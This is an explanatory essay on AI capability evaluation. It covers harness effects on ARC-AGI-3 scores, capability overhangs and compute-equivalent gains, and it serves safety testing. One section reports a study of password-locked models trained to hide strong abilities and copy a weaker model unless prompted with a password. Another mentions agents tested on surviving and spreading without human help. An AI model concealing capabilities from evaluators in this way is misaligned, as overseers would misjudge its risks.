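In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. The model's weights don't change as it plays, so this is in-context learning in which the demonstrations are its own earlier moves and their results.

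A score compares the model with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

    level score = (human actions / model's actions)², at most 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At the launch in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

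The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and neither explains the games to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

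ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness's effect depends on reasoning effort, ranging from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score. This is plausibly because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't need to work the game out again on every turn, whereas a model that loses it can make up for some of the loss by thinking harder each time. The dip at low effort in the Standard harness is unexplained and may be partly noise, since ARC Prize uses single runs. The 99.9% run cost about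 $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize treats only the Standard results as a like-for-like comparison between companies. It treats the Provider Adapter results as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, and it now publishes both results with labels. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, but it does not claim that Astra is such a system.

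### Who gets the credit

In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many people instead compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with the Provider Adapter, which changes both the model and the harness. TNW, a technology news site, points out this mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. It still calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% an enormous jump. The headline overstates the harness's effect, because a similar change of harness did not bring Sol anywhere near 99.9%.

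OpenAI had already run that test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (late July 2026) explains why its researchers thought Sol's 7.8% was misleading. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many tokens.

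We can use these figures to roughly repeat the GPT-3 calculation. The score rises by 92.1 points from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra with the Provider Adapter. If we change the model first, the harness adds 37.2 points, or 40% of the rise. If we change the harness first, its share depends on how much Sol gains from it on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. If that gain was the same 25 points as on the public games, the harness accounts for 27% of the rise. The model would then account for between 60% and 73%, depending on which is changed first.

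The assumption behind the 27% is shaky. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects higher scores on the unpublished set, but Sol scored higher on the public ones. OpenAI's set-up for Sol may also have differed from the one ARC Prize used for Astra. The 37 points may understate how much the adapter helps Astra, because scores are capped at 100% and Astra had little room left to improve.

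On AI Impacts' measure, the harness would account for more of the jump. Between late March and late July, the best score in the Standard harness rose from 0.37% to 30.2%, scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That is about 7.5 points a month. Astra arrived about six weeks later. Its 62.7% is about three months ahead of a straight-line trend and its 99.9% about eight, so most of the apparent lead comes from mixing harnesses. Both leads are far below the ten-year threshold. On an exponential trend there is no discontinuity, since an eightyfold rise in four months would have taken the score past 100% by September. AI Impacts' researchers lean towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, but a score capped at 100% can't follow one for long.

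### What poor prompts can hide

Anyone who compares 7.8% with 99.9% mistakes a gain from the method for a gain from the model. The opposite mistake is to test a better model so badly that its improvement doesn't show. From the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model to the 1.3-billion-parameter one, the score on Romanian to English rises from 2.7 to 3.15 BLEU without examples, and from 20.7 to 29.2 with 64 examples. A tester who used only the prompt without examples would have concluded that nearly quadrupling the model's size made little difference to translation.

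Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 may have been a milder case. In July its 7.8% looked far worse than Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's rerun suggests that the harness caused some of the gap, but it doesn't show that Sol was the better model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, although Sol's figure comes from the public games with the new settings and Opus 5's from the official leaderboard. The comparison corrects for a poor method only in Sol's score, so it risks crediting Sol with gains that came from the settings.

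### Holding the method fixed

The first remedy is to test every model with the same prompt, harness and scoring, so that only the model changes. ARC Prize created its Standard harness for this reason. The foundation also tests models itself, because companies' self-reported scores often differ in prompting and data.

Using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that discards this reasoning removes something they depend on. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older interface to OpenAI's models, one that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the same harness affected the two companies' models differently.

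François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that he would allow general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but not harnesses built to solve it. According to The Decoder, he accepts that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and costs. His rule prevents the worst distortions but gives up the strict comparison that a single harness was meant to provide.

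A fixed method also cannot show what kind of improvement a model has made. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, it could state the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Under either explanation, the gain comes from a change in the model's weights, but it may not carry over to other tasks.

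Comparing scores also requires the rest of the test to stay the same. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. In its September post, ARC Prize describes the baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which is easier to match. If ARC Prize also changed the baseline it uses for scoring, that change would account for some of the rise since March. Spending limits can change as well. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000.

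### Rerunning old models with new methods

The other remedy is to test old models with the new method. Suppose three models released a year apart score 20, 22 and 24 on a benchmark, and a year later a new model with a new prompt scores 50. The 26-point gain is 13 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in one year, so the discontinuity is 12 years. If the three old models score 40, 42 and 44 with the new prompt, the new model's gain is six points, or three years of progress, and the discontinuity shrinks to two years.

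In the rerun, most of the jump is due to the prompt instead of the model, but the jump was still real. In the year the prompt came out, anybody using the best existing model could go from 24 to 44 by switching to that prompt. The rerun scores are therefore better for forecasting models, though the best scores at the time are a better record of what people could do in a given year.

Several groups have reported reruns on ARC-AGI-3 with much larger effects than OpenAI's two settings. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source software kit for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, and compares this with the official 30.16%. The developers are reporting on their own product, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. If the result holds up, a model released before Astra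 could already score near the maximum, and much less of the jump in September would be due to Astra.

A new harness can also contain knowledge of the test, just as searched prompts gave BERT answers it might not have known. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes a system in which agents play the public games and learn from one another. GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Following a manual shows that a model can read and apply instructions, not that it can work out the rules of an unknown game. These scores can't show how Gemini 3.7 Flash would have done on the games when they were new to everyone.

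Researchers can check whether a harness is tailored to particular games by trying it on games its designers never saw. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. Retained reasoning and compaction are safer because they are general features with no information about any particular game.

A new prompting method may also work badly on an old model, as adding examples did for the smallest GPT-3 model on LAMBADA. Taking each model's best score over several methods helps, but only if every model gets a similar number of tries. Otherwise the favoured model benefits from its extra attempts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted in TNW, use the term "benchmaxxing" for deliberately rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

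Cost limits how far anyone can take this. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on one benchmark came to about $359,000 at list prices. Old models may also no longer be available in the same form, which is one possible reason Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce some of OpenAI's French scores less than a year after the GPT-3 paper.

Reruns can only use methods that somebody has already found. A tester who reran the original GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems in 2021, with ordinary examples in the prompt, would have missed most of the ability that prompts with worked solutions elicited the following year.

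## Estimating what a model can do but has not yet shown

GPT-3's unused arithmetic ability in 2021 was a capability overhang, meaning an ability that existing models have but current methods do not yet bring out. Researchers cannot measure an overhang directly because they do not yet have the method that would reveal it. They can look back at how much past methods improved performance, or deliberately hide an ability in a model and see which methods recover it.

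### Why a failed test proves little

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer with early access to GPT-3, argued in July 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling means having the model generate text. A right answer that the model could not have guessed or copied shows that it has the ability, but a wrong answer can have many other causes. *GPT-3 Creative Writing* lists the four most common as too little room for the prompt, a badly written prompt, tokens that hide the spelling of words, and random word choice during generation. Gwern considers that the model may lack the ability only after ruling these out.

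In an early example, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong by testing them on AI Dungeon, a game whose developers had trained its model further on text adventures. Douglas Summers-Stay then tried the failed questions on GPT-3 itself, and it answered half of them correctly.

Gwern also reports that better prompting raises GPT-3's accuracy above 70% on WiC, a test of word meaning on which OpenAI's researchers had found it no better than chance. If that figure is right, GPT-3 already had the ability, and T0's gain on WiC after training looks a little less like new learning, though T0 was built from a different model.

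A model can also look incapable because it is continuing the kind of text it was given. When asked "How many bonks are in a quoit?", GPT-3 answered that there are three. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* lists several such exchanges. In most lists of questions and answers, every question has an answer, so inventing one is a reasonable continuation even for a model that can tell sense from nonsense. Gwern's remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to answer nonsense questions.

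Gwern's standard is whether any prompt works. Taken literally, it could never show that a model lacks an ability, because no tester can try every prompt and some prompts supply the ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem by defining a model as having a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary would not. By this definition, Gemini did not have a Kalamang vocabulary, however well it translated with a word list in its prompt.

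A failed test still counts for something, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and m the chance that the test misses an ability the model has. Then

    P(able, given failure) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and m is 40%, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 29%. Five failures with independent prompts would lower it to 1%. But testers use the same known methods, so their prompts tend to fail together. If there is a 10% chance that no known method would bring the ability out, the chance that every prompt misses it cannot fall below 10%, and the probability that the model has the ability stays above 9% after any number of failures.

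Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. A weak ability should have shifted the probabilities slightly, even if the model still answered wrongly. This result is therefore better evidence of inability than wrong answers alone, though only for one kind of prompt.

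### Methods measured in training compute

To estimate how large overhangs have been, one can add up what past methods contributed, but a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on trivia. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, and measure its score with the new method. Then estimate the computing C′ that a model without the method would need to reach the same score:

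    compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the method raised the score as much as training with five times the computing would have.

They took their data from published papers, so for most methods they could only set a lower limit on the gain. On SuperGLUE, for example, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used 26 times as much computing in training. Adding examples therefore helped the smaller model more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives their estimates for six of the methods.

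| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | unchanged |
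| Verification: a tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics | 200 times |
| AlphaCode's methods for training on and choosing among programs | about 6 on programming | under twice |
| InstructGPT's tuning | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed methods had gains above 5. When a method needed fine-tuning, it typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training.

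The measure depends heavily on the test. In the GPT-3 results for Romanian translation, the 350-million-parameter model with 64 sentence pairs outscored the 175-billion-parameter model, partly because a badly worded question held the larger model back. This is a gain of more than 500. On TriviaQA, the 2.7-billion-parameter model with 64 examples only just outscored the 13-billion-parameter model with none, a gain of about five. Davidson and colleagues warn about gains as high as the Romanian one, because they may mean only that extra training does little for the score.

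Their own most extreme figures have a similar cause. Other researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM on mathematical and scientific papers and took the most common of many answers. A fitted trend line put the gain from this at 1,200,000 on a test of competition mathematics and at 6 on school word problems. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high. They note that the largest PaLM was undertrained for its size, which inflates the estimate for step-by-step reasoning, and that the inventors of a method tend to choose tests on which it does well. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the whole set gives a fair idea of the typical benefit.

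The figures also overstate how much unused ability the models had, because some of the methods add new abilities. Toolformer's calculator does sums that the model could not do. Training PaLM on 118GB of scientific papers used about a tenth as much computing as its pretraining, enough to teach it a good deal of mathematics. Prompting methods that leave out such material are the clearest evidence of unused ability, but they make up only part of the list.

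### Abilities locked behind a password

With an ordinary model, a researcher who fails to bring out an ability cannot tell whether the method was weak or the ability was missing. Greenblatt and colleagues removed this uncertainty by making models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model:

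    training data = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

The main experiments tested open models with seven billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. The weaker model was usually Pythia with one billion parameters.

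The multiple-choice task shows that a few-shot test can completely miss an ability. Every prompt contained a correctly answered question, but the locked model had learned to answer the next question badly. Anyone judging the model by these prompts would have concluded that it knew little.

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did not do much better than four. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have elicited an ability the model already had. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

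The recovery usually spread beyond the problems used in training. A model locked on both programming and mathematics regained both after training on only one. This mostly held even when Greenblatt and colleagues had given each area its own password, although on MMLU the results varied by subject.

Poor demonstrations recovered much less. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older Meta model, the scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below what the password produced, no matter how many answers they used. They point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have missed some abilities. When the task was explaining mistakes in programs, even training on the reference explanations left scores well below the ceiling. Training on demonstrations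 written by the strong model itself nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the quality of the examples limited the scores, rather than their number.

An evaluator without any good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a correct answer. For such cases, Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of training by reward. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating the billion-parameter Pythia, which almost never solves such problems. A model that solved one problem in 10,000 would produce about three correct solutions in 32,000 attempts, which is hardly enough to learn from.

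These results are probably a little too encouraging about natural overhangs. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of their models to do the task well, so the strong behaviour may have been easier to elicit than an ability the models had never used. To check this, they trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still few. The experiments also show little about prompting, because the researchers did not try to make the locks resist clever prompts.

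Fine-tuning could fail for other reasons in stronger systems. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that a model might do a task best by a method unlike a human's, so training it to imitate people would make it worse. A model might also acquire abilities in context that fine-tuning cannot easily reproduce. Many-shot translation is a mild example, since a fine-tuned Gemma model did better at Efik translation when its training sentences were also in the prompt.

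### Safety margins in test results

Developers who choose safeguards based on test scores have to allow for methods that somebody will find after the test. METR (2024) recommends a safety margin because the developer may improve its own use of the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may do so too, particularly if someone steals the weights. To get a rough idea of how large the margin should be, METR built agents on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and measured how much OpenAI's further training had helped them on moderately easy tasks. It calls these experiments preliminary.

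Davidson and colleagues propose using the best available methods during the test, treating the result as a lower bound, and lowering the score that triggers protective measures. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Someone who could try a task with a 10% success rate ten times and recognise success would succeed about 65% of the time, so the low bar is less cautious than it seems, even without new methods.

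A developer can also build the margin into its testing schedule. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it set an "alert threshold" meant to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. It also aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding, the supporting software that turns a model into an agent. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

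The estimates from Davidson and colleagues suggest that a method could easily produce a gain as large as such an interval. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 is nearly as large as a sixfold increase in computing, and a gain of 20 is equivalent to more than one and a half sixfold increases. This is probably why DeepMind counted progress in fine-tuning separately. The comparison is rough, since the gains were measured on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and nobody has shown that they carry over to dangerous tasks.

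OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to its safety policy as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026 the company acted on a model it had not fully measured, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased Astra. This shifts the burden of proof, because a developer that acts when it can no longer rule out an ability does not depend on having found the right method to demonstrate it.

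The most recent policies also give outsiders a larger role. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for published Risk Reports and their external review. In April, Anthropic had authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer can ask whether the company tried hard enough to elicit an ability, which a low score alone does not show.

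The right size for the safety margin is unsettled. A framework text that METR published in November 2025 requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" and "appropriate safety margins", but the passage quantifies neither. The right margin also depends on who holds the weights. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer who controls access through an API may need a smaller margin, because it can watch for risky new uses and restrict them. A developer who has released the weights cannot withdraw the model, so it has to allow for every method anyone finds later.

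### Whether an overhang makes progress sudden

A new prompting method needs no training run, so anyone with access to a suitable model can use it on the day it appears. The effect can be large, as the reruns of Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with new harnesses suggest. A good method improves every model able to use it, while a bigger training run takes months and improves one model. Larger models often gain the most, so the overhang may grow as models get larger.

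To compare such gains with AI Impacts' threshold of ten years for a substantial discontinuity, one can convert them into time. Suppose that developers quadruple their training compute every year, and that nothing else improves. A method is then worth

    years of progress = log(compute-equivalent gain) / log 4

A gain of 5 is worth a little over a year of progress, and a gain of 26 about two years and four months. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is worth about six years, but it was measured on what the model's training rewarded. Ten years would take a gain of about a million, and Davidson and colleagues find the only estimate of that size hard to believe. If models also improve through better algorithms, each method is worth less time. The typical method therefore produces a jump of a year or two on some tests, which is noticeable but far from a sharp break in progress.

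Methods also tend to develop in stages. Gwern reports that users got GPT-3 to solve a simple mathematics problem by recasting it as a dialogue with an anime character, although it failed when it had to answer in one step. In 2021, researchers had models write out intermediate results, before Wei, Wang and colleagues published their scores for worked solutions. The method had therefore been spreading among users for some time before the gain that looks sudden in the published scores. Later researchers added planning steps, follow-up questions and votes over many answers, each improving on the one before.

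AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs, shows the same thing within one project. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with one billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but only three of the six raised the score when they were added. Outsiders saw all six at once, so gradual improvement inside a company can look like a jump to everyone else. Davidson and colleagues suspect that adding more methods for the same task brings diminishing returns, but they found too few studies of combined methods to confirm this.

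The possible improvement is also limited because a method cannot bring out an ability the model lacks. Worked solutions barely helped the eight-billion-parameter PaLM with school mathematics, and GPT-3 did not improve on parity no matter how many examples it was given. The computing a method requires also limits its effect. Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores many lines of reasoning and drops the poor ones, uses around 100 times as much computing per problem as a single worked solution. In principle, such a method is available for every model at once, but few people would use it for everyday questions.

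The strongest case that capabilities can appear suddenly comes from tasks a model cannot attempt at all without supporting software. One team connected GPT-4 to web search, documentation and a laboratory robot, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. Compute-equivalent gain is undefined here, because no amount of extra training would let a language model operate a robot without such software. A small improvement in the software can take a system like this from never finishing a task to sometimes finishing it, especially when the task has many steps that must all succeed.

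Even so, early agents had clear limits. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agent designs on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.
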